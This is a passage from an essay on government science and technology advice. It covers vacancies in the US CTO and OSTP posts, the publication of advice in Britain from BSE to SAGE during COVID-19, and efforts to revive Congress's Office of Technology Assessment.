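A president who wants the post filled can move much faster. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as director on March 25, 2025, nine weeks after Trump's inauguration, according to the White House's *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025). AIP reported a vote of 74 to 25. He was still director in November 2026, when Donovan criticized his views on research funding in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026).

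### Four explanations for an empty chair

A vacancy most obviously suggests that the president does not care about the subject. If so, the staff and money around the post should shrink too, as they did in 2017–2019. OSTP's staff fell from roughly 105 at the end of Obama's presidency, judging by the Congressional Research Service's figures for temporary staff, to 58 in April 2019. Trump then asked Congress to cut the office's budget.

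The same test gives a different result for Biden. OSTP's staff list from October 2022 has 136 names. Congress raised the office's funding by almost 20 percent for fiscal 2023, and Biden had put its director in the cabinet. He evidently cared about science advice, though perhaps less about this part of it. In May 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress had created, urged him to appoint a CTO immediately. It also complained that the government's AI coordination office had operated for most of its existence with three full-time employees, all on loan from other agencies.

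A president may instead prefer advisers he can pick without the Senate. Trump named the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*), before taking office and three months before nominating Klein. Sacks was a special government employee, a status that limited him to 130 days of service. He left in March 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*) and became co-chair of the outside council.

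The informal post then stood empty as well, for about six months. In late September Trump was looking for a replacement (Curi 2026, *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*). He chose Jay Clayton, who already had a full-time job as director of national intelligence, and put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Klein had been CTO since January, and his official biography lists AI first among his subjects (Technology Modernization Fund, *Ethan Klein*), but filling the CTO post had not brought responsibility for AI back to it.

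A third possible explanation is that presidents nominate people but the Senate does not confirm them, and something like this did happen to Obama. From Reagan to George W. Bush, presidents made 25 nominations for OSTP associate director, and everyone they named was eventually confirmed. Obama made 11 nominations, and the Senate approved five. He nominated Philip Coyle, a weapons-testing expert, three times without success and had to install him temporarily while the Senate was in recess. Biden may have concluded from this that it was not worth trying. The Senate's records would not show such a decision, and only the recollections or papers of Biden's staff could confirm it.

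I doubt it was the main reason, though.

Biden's party controlled the Senate throughout his term, and the Senate twice confirmed a director for him. Associate director posts were also vacant before Obama's difficulties. President Carter nominated no associate directors, and all four posts had confirmed holders for only about five of the office's first 45 years.

Finally, the post may have stayed empty because nobody could say what the CTO was for. Nextgov describes past holders as concerned mostly with creating jobs through technology and making agencies work better, while Klein's biography lists AI, quantum technology, nuclear energy and biotechnology. Members of Congress who asked Biden for a CTO in 2022 wanted help with radio spectrum policy, and the AI committee wanted consistent preparation for AI. OSTP's website listed the principal deputy without describing her duties. A list of decisions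 delayed because there was no CTO would help show whether the post was needed. If no decisions were delayed, either the deputies were doing the CTO's job or no job required the title.

Relying on deputies may still have drawbacks. Blevins and Roan note that officials with Senate confirmation sometimes have more influence in disputes between agencies, and that Congress may find it harder to oversee an office without them. Temporary staff raise a separate concern about outside influence. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped pay for officials in Biden's administration through the Federation of American Scientists, including at least two at OSTP. His organization denied any undue influence and called OSTP "chronically underfunded".

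### Britain's gaps without a Senate

A British prime minister can appoint an adviser without a vote, so vacancies in these posts must have other causes. Liam Maxwell, who had been the government's chief technology officer, became national technology adviser in 2016 and left for Amazon two years later. The title seems to have gone unused until June 2021, when Boris Johnson gave it to Patrick Vallance, who was already Government Chief Scientific Adviser. After Vallance left in 2023, the government separated the two jobs again, and Dave Smith, an engineer from Rolls-Royce, became national technology adviser.

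Ministers also wanted a chief digital officer to lead digital work across Whitehall. The Cabinet Office advertised the job in 2019 and again, with a slightly different title, in 2020, but appointed nobody. In January 2021 it announced a Central Digital and Data Office with its own chair and executive director, and a new head for the existing Government Digital Service. Four years later the government merged the two bodies.

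Ministers advertised the job twice and then created more posts than they had planned, so low priority does not explain the vacancy well. Perhaps the job was too broad for one person, or the salary was too low to attract anyone who could do it. The applications and the interview panel's notes would show which.

### What research on vacancies has found

Empty posts are common throughout the US government. In *Vacant Offices* (2009), the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell found that Senate-confirmed posts lacked a confirmed or recess-appointed holder between 15 and 25 percent of the time from 1977 to 2005. She argued that vacancies lead to inaction and confuse staff, though she also saw some benefits. By her measure, which counts a post held by an acting official as vacant, the US CTO post has been vacant at several times the average rate since 2017.

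In *Control without Confirmation* (2021), the political scientist Christina Kinane tracked whether Senate-confirmed posts in the fifteen executive departments were held by a confirmed official, a temporary one or nobody over about four decades. Her results suggest that presidents tend to leave posts empty deliberately where they want an agency to do less, and to use temporary officials where they want it to do more but expect opposition in the Senate.

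Her data do not cover OSTP, which is part of the White House rather than a department. Still, the two CTO gaps resemble her two patterns. Trump left posts empty in an office he wanted to shrink, and Biden used deputies in an office he was expanding. Two cases cannot confirm the theory, but they show that vacancy counts can mislead when they ignore who is doing the work.

In *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), Christopher Piper and David Lewis concluded that vacancies generally hurt performance. Such comparisons are difficult because a president may leave posts empty in agencies he already neglects, which would do badly anyway. They are even harder to apply to the CTO, since nobody measures how well the government is advised on technology.

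### The Digital Service and 18F

Two groups of government technologists, both created in 2014, ended differently. The US Digital Service worked from the White House to repair troubled government websites and systems, and 18F, part of the General Services Administration, built software for other agencies. Neither depended on a Senate-confirmed leader, and neither had its own statute that would have to be repealed to close it.

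On January 20, 2025, Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's campaign to cut the government. The administration dismissed dozens of the office's staff in February, and 21 others resigned together later that month, refusing to use their skills to damage public services. In early March, the General Services Administration closed its technology team, 18F, and laid off the staff. The Digital Service kept its initials, its place in the White House and its legal existence, so a list of vacant or abolished offices would not include it.

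## Publishing the advice: mad cow disease to COVID-19

When advice to a government stays private, the public has only the minister's account of it. Suppose a minister announces that his scientists consider drone spraying safe. A woman who lives beside a sprayed field cannot find out whether they said so, how sure they were, or whether anyone measured the drift near houses. If the claim proves wrong, she cannot tell whether the minister or the scientists misled her, and she may stop trusting either.

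Ministers still have reasons for keeping advice private. They may not have decided what to do yet, and they often fear that an uncertain warning will cause panic. Advisers may want privacy so that they can speak frankly or avoid harassment. OTA routinely published its reports, but British governments published what their advisers told them only after a series of crises forced them to.

### Reassurance about beef

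Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in late 1986. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the judgment far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the press. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. The new form had killed 86 people by February 2001.

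Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry that reported in October 2000. He concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. But they had known since February 1988 that some civil servants suspected a danger to people, and they did not tell the public. Phillips wrote that the object of the government's presentation "was sedation". Officials tended to treat dissenting scientists with derision. This summary comes from Nick Brown in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. Brown was a Labour minister with an obvious interest in a Conservative government's failures, but he kept closely to Phillips's findings.

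By September 1994, new research had significantly changed the scientific view of the risk. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports Phillips's finding that at least some of the people making public statements knew that humans might have caught the disease. Ministers had already said that beef was safe, so they could not easily admit doubt. They could instead have said that beef was probably safe and that they were removing the riskiest parts of the carcass in case it was not. The news of 1996 would still have been terrible, but fewer people would have felt betrayed.

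Ministers also asked their scientific committees to settle questions of policy. Participants at a 2001 discussion, summarized by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001), noted that the first committee began as an informal working party and ended up making policy. It recommended banning the sale of meat and bone meal as cattle feed, but did not realize how much of it farmers already had in store. A commentary on the inquiry, *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, accused the government of manipulating a later committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee. Ministers who could say they had followed the scientists' advice had less to answer for, even when the scientists knew little about farms or slaughterhouses.

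### Rules that depended on ministers

Nearly a quarter of the issues that Phillips raised concerned scientific advisory committees, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 2000). The government had already issued its first guidelines on scientific advice in 1997 and revised them in July 2000, and a draft code of practice for advisory committees followed in March 2001, according to the Royal Society. The revised guidelines told departments to seek a wide range of advice, especially where the science was uncertain, and to publish it along with the relevant papers.

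The new Food Standards Agency went further by holding its board meetings in public and publishing its advice to ministers. Participants in the 2001 discussion thought the public meetings seemed to work, though the board still did some business in private.

Brown distinguished scientific advice, which he thought the public should see, from policy advice, which ministers could keep private while they considered their options. This was a sensible division, but his successors did not have to respect it. When Tony Wright, a Labour MP, asked whether every department would publish its scientific advice, Brown could promise this only for his own. Robert Maclennan, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that Brown would not be minister forever and that only a legal requirement would last. The government had recently resisted amendments to its freedom of information bill that would have created a right to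 see factual advice to ministers.

That September, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist who had served on the Phillips inquiry, complained that the government had already forgotten the lesson. It had decided to hold its inquiries into the foot-and-mouth epidemic in private. According to Just Food, he thought ministers still cared more about avoiding criticism than about openness.

### David Nutt's lecture

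By 2009 the public could at least see when ministers rejected advice on illegal drugs. In 2008 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs published a report recommending that cannabis stay in class C, the lowest of three legal categories. The government moved it to class B anyway, and nobody lost a job as a result.

David Nutt, the council's chairman, criticized this decision in a lecture at King's College London. He ranked 20 drugs by harm, with alcohol fifth, tobacco ninth and cannabis eleventh, and accused a former home secretary of distorting and devaluing scientific research. The college's Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published the lecture in October 2009, and Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt over it within days.

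Johnson complained that the government's adviser was confusing its message about the dangers of drugs. He had a point, since a drug's legal class also reflects the message ministers want to send and what the police can enforce, and Nutt's ranking covered neither. Nutt replied that he had given an academic lecture on evidence the council had already considered. Five other members of the council resigned in the next two weeks, and the public had reason to wonder whether the remaining advisers were saying what they thought.

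Scientists drew up a set of principles within a week of Nutt's dismissal, and the government published its own version in March 2010. An earlier government draft would have asked ministers and advisers to work toward a shared position. The government removed that request after scientists objected that independent advisers have no duty to agree with ministers. The final principles let advisers discuss their advice in public even when it conflicted with policy, and asked ministers to explain publicly why they had rejected it. Advisers had to respect ministers' right to decide on other grounds. Both sides were also to avoid undermining "mutual trust", and a home secretary could still accuse an adviser like Nutt of doing that.

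The government also promised to publish scientific advice unless it had an overriding reason not to, such as national security, but it kept control over the timing.

### SAGE in private

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser assembles it when an emergency begins and invites whoever seems most useful. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, examines how SAGE worked during the pandemic. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry.

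SAGE first met about the new virus on January 22, 2020. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. It had met 105 times by February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

Cabinet Office officials sent most of the questions. Subgroups of modelers, behavioral scientists and others worked on them and reported to the main group. Civil servants could watch the meetings but normally did not join in. The group's staff then wrote minutes that gave a single agreed view, and Vallance and Whitty approved them and briefed the prime minister. They did not tell the group what ministers had said, which protected the scientists from political pressure but meant they seldom learned what became of their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioral group, said its advice often seemed to vanish "into a black hole".

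Before COVID-19, British governments released papers from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) only after an emergency was over, and the Cabinet Office, not the scientists, decided when. When Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered a national lockdown on March 23, 2020, the government had published one batch of SAGE's papers, three days earlier, but no minutes or official list of members.

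Pressure grew in April, when the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, then convened a rival group called Independent SAGE, which published its advice. Susan Michie, who advised both groups, said the official group's secrecy was the main reason for setting up Independent SAGE. Nutt had similarly started his own drugs committee after his dismissal.

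On May 4 the government named the participants who had agreed to be named. On May 29, more than four months after the first meeting, it published the minutes of every meeting so far. Vallance had asked for publication. After May 29, papers normally appeared within two weeks. According to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*, 684 papers and minutes had been published by the end of April 2021. Lowry (2021) quotes a parliamentary committee that regretted the initial delays but welcomed the steady publication that followed.

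### Narrow advice and "following the science"

Hallett found that SAGE gave high-quality advice and did not need fundamental change. But Vallance and Whitty had chosen its first participants largely from people they knew of, and Vallance conceded that this put diversity at risk. Leon Danon, a modeler at Bristol, said that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modeling group, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Whitty thought that inviting every interest would leave scientists less time to challenge one another. Hallett accepted the danger and recommended a register of experts that the Government Office for Science would refresh through open calls.

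The minutes narrowed the advice further by giving ministers a unified statement, as a review after the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended. The modeler Mark Woolhouse said this format pushed ministers toward a limited set of options because it left out minority views. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended it. He said a prime minister given several opinions would ask his advisers which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett thought the format worked well on balance, but wanted the minutes to state how confident the group was and what it was unsure about, which SAGE had done only occasionally.

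Neither SAGE nor any equivalent group covered economics. The Treasury relied on its own staff and never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. In October 2020, seven months after the first lockdown began, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

Meanwhile, ministers told the public they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. Hallett criticized it for hiding the economic and political judgments behind each decision, and for suggesting that science had a single fixed answer. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, thought ministers used it as a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase by February 28, after talking to Whitty, but his government went on using it.

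The early science was partly wrong. The BBC reported that Vallance told the inquiry scientists had been mistaken to think they could use mild restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. A lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1, according to modeling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). Other experts could not check SAGE's assumptions in early March because they had not seen them. We cannot know whether those experts would have persuaded anyone in time if they had.

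### Whether publication silences advisers

SAGE's clearest case of timid advice happened in private. John Edmunds, one of its modelers, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in early March 2020 because it did not know whether they were politically acceptable. The group was guessing what ministers wanted. Publication might have made that harder, because outsiders would have asked why the modelers had left out the strongest measure. People who defend private advice predict instead that publication will make advice timid, since no scientist wants to be on record as having predicted a disaster that never came.

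SAGE did not become more cautious after it began to publish. On September 21, 2020, it recommended considering a short lockdown, or circuit breaker. Johnson chose weaker restrictions. The government released the minutes on October 12, and the gap between the advice and the policy caused a political dispute. The release embarrassed ministers, but it let the public judge a decision that was still open. Hallett later found that an early circuit breaker might have shortened or even prevented the November lockdown.

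Even where the written advice is frank, some scientists may have shared doubts only in phone calls, which minutes do not record.

The evidence better supports the other prediction, that publication exposes advisers to attack. Many of SAGE's scientists received threats. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam's family received death threats. Whitty agrees that the government should normally publish advice, but he worries about publishing names because frightened scientists may refuse to help next time.

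But Whitty and Van-Tam were famous from standing beside ministers at televised press conferences, so leaving their names off a list would not have hidden them. Angela McLean, now chief scientific adviser, noted that nobody representing other kinds of evidence appeared with them, which made it look as if scientists were in charge. Hallett thought that talk of following the science might have contributed to the abuse.

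Government use of the advice also exposed the scientists who wrote it to criticism. In autumn 2020 modelers drafted scenarios of how bad the epidemic could become if nobody acted. Ministers used these to help justify the second lockdown, and when the worst did not happen, newspapers and politicians attacked the modelers for failed predictions. Secrecy had not protected advisers in earlier cases. Campaigners objected to Anne Glover's role in Brussels partly because they could not see her advice, and Nutt lost his post over a lecture, not over his council's published reports.

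### What surveys can and cannot show

Ipsos, a polling company, regularly asks between one and two thousand British adults whether they generally trust people in various occupations to tell the truth. The share who trusted scientists rose from 63 percent in 1997, the year after the BSE announcement, to more than 80 percent in 2020. Fewer than a quarter trusted government ministers in either year, so ministers had good reason to want to appear alongside scientists.

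That question does not separate government scientists from others. In the 1990s the same company, then called MORI, asked how much confidence people had in what different groups of scientists said about environmental issues. Fewer than half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in government scientists, compared with about three-quarters for scientists working with environmental groups.

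Trust in the government itself fell quickly during the pandemic. The Reuters Institute at Oxford commissioned online surveys in which about 2,000 people rated each source of coronavirus information from 0 to 10 for trustworthiness. The share who gave the government at least 6 fell from 67 percent in April 2020 to 48 percent in late May. SAGE's secrecy may have contributed, but a likelier cause is the news on May 22 that Cummings had traveled across England during the lockdown.

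No survey isolates the effect of publishing advice. Trust in scientists rose while governments were opening up their committees, but there could be many other reasons for that. The best argument for publishing is that it let people check the advice and how governments used it. After May 2020, anyone could compare SAGE's advice with the government's decisions, and other scientists could look for errors. The Food Standards Agency's public meetings gave people a similar chance. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, also made it clear whom to hold responsible when she told the public on April 23, 2020, that the science would "never be exact" and that her government would have to make careful judgments.

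Some practices that looked open mainly shifted blame from ministers to scientists. Ministers who asked the BSE committees to settle policy could present the result as science. Press conferences with scientists had the same effect during the pandemic. So did publishing SAGE's papers while keeping the economic advice private, which made science look like the only basis for decisions.

Hallett recommended that in future emergencies governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as soon as possible, unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security or personal safety. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) agreed that openness matters, and the Government Office for Science will try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as it can. But the guidance commits it to publishing only "as and when appropriate", and the response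 leaves "the government of the day" to decide whether sharing advice is too risky. Maclennan warned in 2001 that openness would last only if the law required it, and SAGE still needs ministers' consent to publish.

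## What replaced OTA, and the attempts to rebuild it

The US Congress has a law that calls for technical advice but no office to give it, while the British government publishes its scientists' advice even though no law requires it to. Since OTA closed, other bodies have taken on parts of its job, especially the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Members of Congress have been trying to bring OTA back since 2001, and their latest bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

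### The National Academies, CRS and borrowed scientists

The House committee that ended OTA's funding expected the Congressional Research Service (CRS), GAO and the National Academy of Sciences to cover whatever Congress still needed. Congress at first turned to the National Academies, the private, nonprofit bodies that advise the government on science, engineering and medicine. Its requests rose from the usual 22 or so studies per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then fell back to the old average by 2001–02, according to Peter Blair, who ran one of the Academies' divisions. CRS suggests several possible reasons for the drop, including tight budgets and reports that did not suit Congress.

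Speed was probably one of the reasons. Blair told a House committee in 2006 that an average Academies study took 18 months, and that getting a contract through a federal agency often took six to nine months before that, for a total of 24 to 27 months. That is about as long as OTA's reports took. The contract also makes Congress depend on the executive branch to start a study, a dependence OTA's founders wanted to escape. Blair added that the Academies' search for consensus made them less suited to weighing policies that involve value judgments. He suggested that they set up a unit that worked more like OTA.

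The Congressional Research Service (CRS) had about 600 staff in 2020, roughly 320 of them analysts and lawyers, and it finished most of its work within hours, days or weeks. But Congress has never directed it to do technology assessments. In 1999 CRS moved most of its science specialists into units that dealt with subjects such as energy and defense. Blair thought this diluted its coverage of science policy, while CRS's managers thought it made their analysis more complete.

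Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and other societies have also placed scientists on congressional staffs as fellows, usually for a year. Unlike a National Academies committee, a fellow can be present when staff write a bill on drone spraying, for example. But she works for one member or committee, so the other party has little reason to rely on her, and she normally leaves when the year ends.

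### From a border study to a team

GAO's work on technology assessment began in 2001, when Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment and report the results to the Senate by June 2002. Three senators asked for a study of technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. It published the report in November 2002.

For several years Congress could not decide whether it wanted more technology assessments from GAO. GAO asked for $545,000 for fiscal 2005, enough for four staff and one assessment a year. The House Appropriations Committee encouraged the work but did not mention the money, and the Senate committee said that GAO should do assessments only when the leaders of both chambers supported them. A 2004 Senate bill to write the work into law did not pass. GAO published no reports labeled as technology assessments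 between April 2005 and July 2010, although Congress had given it $2.5 million for them in fiscal 2008.

The turning point came when negotiators of a 2018 spending act encouraged GAO to create a "more prominent office" for science and technology and ordered it to submit a plan. GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. It planned to expand the team from 49 analysts to 70 by that autumn, and eventually to between 100 and 140, depending on how much work Congress requested.

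GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, fewer than one a year. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by GAO's acting head (Brown, 2026), lists 44 since 2019, or about six a year. That list includes studies still under way, so the number of finished reports is somewhat lower. Eight of the titles concern artificial intelligence, in uses from drug development to cybersecurity. OTA averaged roughly 35 publications a year over about two decades, but that figure includes many background papers and case studies, while GAO's list leaves out its short products.

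It is harder to tell whether the team has doubled or tripled in size as planned, because Brown's testimony gives staff numbers only for GAO as a whole. GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 and expects 3,210 in fiscal 2027, even if Congress grants the 5.9 percent funding increase GAO has requested. The team now has to compete for posts while the agency shrinks.

### Working inside an audit agency

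By GAO's own count, at least 95 percent of its work comes from requests by Congress or from laws that order a study. For the biometrics report, GAO followed its usual audit procedures and added two meetings, run with the National Academies, at which 35 outside experts gave advice. It continued to use such meetings, along with cost-benefit analysis, scenarios and ratings of how mature a technology is. According to GAO, its assessments offer policy options for promoting a technology or regulating its effects. In the drone case, GAO might describe what the sprayers can do and set out several ways to license them. Unlike OTA, GAO has no board of politicians that chooses its subjects or authorizes the release of its reports.

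GAO also publishes two-page summaries called Science & Tech Spotlights, and in 2025 it began a series of papers on emerging technologies. The first covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. These publications reach members who do not read long reports, whom OTA struggled to reach.

The American Action Forum, a policy group, argued that GAO offered few policy options in its technology work, had less in-house expertise than OTA, and needed to improve its direct advice to members. GAO has since made policy options a standard part of its assessments, so the first criticism probably has less force now. The second is hard to judge without knowing who is on the team. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* mentions physical scientists, biologists and aerospace engineers on the team, but the same staff also oversee federal research programs and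 write guides to managing big projects.

Being part of GAO protects the technology team from being closed as OTA was. GAO regularly does studies for the leaders of over 90 percent of Congress's standing committees, so few members would want to close the agency, and the team has no separate budget line for opponents to cut. The drawback is that GAO's other work can make enemies.

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's funding by 49 percent. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cole, wanted to curb "self-directed, liberal initiatives" (Duffany 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*). Democrats thought the real reason was GAO's repeated findings that the White House had unlawfully withheld money. GAO's leaders warned that the cut could end its technology assessments, although nobody seems to have complained about them. Congress eventually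 gave GAO $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as the year before.

Duffany writes for the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which wants OTA back, and presents the episode as a reason to revive it. The episode is better evidence that GAO's technology work is insecure than that a separate office would be safer. A revived OTA would depend on the same committee and the same bill for its funding, without GAO's many other users to defend it. Congress has never given GAO statutory authority for its technology work, which rests on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. A later committee could easily reverse those instructions.

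### The 2019 study and the option it left out

The 2018 act that led to GAO's new team also ordered a study of whether Congress needed a separate body to advise it on science and technology. CRS hired the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that studies how government works, to carry it out and to examine what help members already had and whether a new body would duplicate others' work.

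NAPA's panel looked at Congress's ability to use advice as well as the supply of it. The number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings, where staff and members learn about a subject, fell by 63 percent between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16. Members' offices were spending more time answering messages from constituents. The panel concluded that the need for expertise was growing while "nearly every indicator of congressional capacity" was getting worse.

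It considered creating a new agency, strengthening GAO and CRS, or strengthening them and adding a small advisory office, and it chose the last option. GAO would do the long assessments and CRS would give more quick answers. A Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would help committees hire specialists, look for coming issues, and lead a council to keep the agencies from duplicating work. The adviser would help with a problem that more reports cannot solve, because a committee with no technical staff may not know how to use a good assessment of drone spraying.

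The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had made clear since 2002 that technology assessment was GAO's job. Michael McCord, a panel member, told Congress that the panel did not consider revival a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen against it for 25 years, and he doubted support for a new OTA would last.

This is a reasonable worry about an office that closed because it lacked determined supporters, but a weaker reason for leaving the option out of the study. Congress had asked about a separate entity partly because members were requesting money for OTA, and the panel could not learn from Congress's past votes how OTA would compare with GAO today.

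Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, made similar criticisms in 2019. They praised the panel for considering Congress's ability to use reports as well as the reports themselves. But they wanted a proper analysis of a modernized OTA, and they doubted that GAO's culture could adapt to questions of values or to long-range forecasting. They also asked how the new adviser would choose topics, who would oversee the office, and what legal powers it would have. The panel had recommended expanding CRS without checking whether it could handle the work, although former employees complained that CRS had become too cautious.

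Congress did not create the adviser. In 2019 and 2020 a House committee on modernizing Congress recommended restoring an improved OTA, but the House left this out when it adopted some of the committee's recommendations in March 2020.

### What the House voted on

Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to authorize $20 million a year for OTA. The first had 87 cosponsors and the second 65, and neither got out of committee. In 2007 Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, put $25 million a year for OTA into an energy bill that also did not become law.

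Supporters forced votes by offering amendments to spending bills. They lost every time, as the table shows, but by smaller margins.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $30 million for a technology assessment center in GAO | 115 | 252 | 31% |
| 2014 | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 164 | 248 | 40% |
| 2016 | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 179 | 223 | 45% |
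| 2017 | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 191 | 236 | 45% |
| 2018 | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 195 | 217 | 47% |

The first vote was about expanding GAO, so it is not quite comparable with the rest. Jack Kingston, the Georgia Republican who then chaired the subcommittee in charge, argued that Congress could already turn to the National Academies, with their "hundreds of people who are technically educated". In 2011, Holt also tried to restart OTA with $2.5 million, and the House rejected that too.

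Mark Takano, a California Democrat, took over from Holt and offered the last three amendments. His 2018 amendment would have passed if 12 opponents had switched. Nextgov's *Bid to revive Capitol Hill tech office fails* (2018) counts only 15 Republicans in favor, so most of his support came from his own party. One of the 15, Greg Walden of Oregon, chaired the committee that handles much technology law. The opponents included Will Hurd and Darrell Issa, two Republicans known for their work on government computing, so interest in technology did not guarantee support for the office.

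Each amendment also had to take its money from elsewhere in the budget. Holt proposed using a fund for the House's historic buildings, and Takano the budget of the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the buildings. Some members may have voted no to protect money for repairs, just as some had worried about the Library of Congress in 1995. The roll calls don't show whether members voted no for that reason or because they opposed OTA.

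In 2019, when Democrats controlled the House, the Appropriations Committee included $6 million for OTA in its bill for Congress's own budget. This was the furthest any attempt to revive OTA has got. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA describes the bill as passed by the House, but the Service's report on that year's spending, *Legislative Branch*, shows that the House never voted on it. House leaders had planned to combine the bill with several others but removed it before the debate. According to Roll Call's *Fight over pay raise for Congress causes Democrats to pull spending bill* (2019), they wanted to avoid an argument about members' salaries.

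The final act that December contained no money for OTA. This is poor evidence of what members thought of the office, but it shows how easily $6 million can be dropped when nobody will hold up a bill to keep it. In 2025 Takano and his allies requested the same amount. Thirty-four members signed the request, weeks before the committee voted to cut GAO by $396.5 million.

### Restarting the old office or designing a new one

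The first legal route is to fund the office that the 1972 act created. Takano's (2018) *Amendment to Division B of Rules Committee Print 115–71* does this in one sentence, which gives OTA $2.5 million for salaries and expenses under that act. To pay for this, it cuts $3.46 million from the Architect of the Capitol. The cut is probably larger because an office spends its salary money within the year, while construction money is spent slowly, so it takes a bigger cut to offset the first year's spending.

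Congress might be able to reopen OTA just by funding it again. It stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies work, in 1995 and restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million. By 2019 the conference was receiving $3.1 million. OTA's case is a little less certain because the act that closed it referred to its "abolition" and provided for the disposal of its property. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggests that Congress also state that it intends the office to operate under the old law.

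This route is quick and avoids a long argument over design, but it would also bring back the features that critics and supporters disliked, including the rule that let only committees, the board and the director start a study. Ordinary members would again have little reason to defend the office.

The second route is to pass a new law that changes the design. Takano and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican senator, tried this in 2019 with nearly identical bills to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. Under the bills, any member could have requested a study, and the office would have chosen among requests by set criteria. Staff could have briefed members and helped them with legislation without waiting for the board. The board would have had to hold at least one meeting a year at which members could propose subjects.

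These changes address the complaint that OTA belonged to committee chairs. They also carry a risk that OTA faced in 1984, when Carter's paper on missile defense bypassed the board's approval and opponents used that against the office.

A new law also takes longer and gives opponents more to dispute. It needs approval from both chambers and the president, and so far the bills have stalled in committee. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican behind the House version, and LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) lists 32 Democrats and no Republicans behind a later version. Sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* again in 2023, and it did not advance either.

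### The 2026 bill and a rival design

Takano introduced the latest version, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with three other Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Like its predecessors, the bill would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. In a press release from Beyer, Takano says Congress cannot go on "flying blind into the future".

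According to Will, the office would report on emerging trends of national importance and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. It would have to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could work there for up to a year.

The two-week deadline responds to the most common complaint about OTA. In two weeks, the office could tell a member what researchers know about drift from drone spraying and where they disagree. It could not work out the cost of each way of regulating the drones unless someone had already done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says the office would produce both quick replies and long assessments. OTA also tried to do both, and its reviewers found that the quick work delayed the long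 reports. Having separate staff for each would help but would require money.

Scientists on loan would bring recent knowledge cheaply, as doctoral students do for POST. But an average OTA report took 26 months, so someone who came for a year would leave before its halfway point. Scientists on leave from companies, who expect to return, may also have to assess their employers' products.

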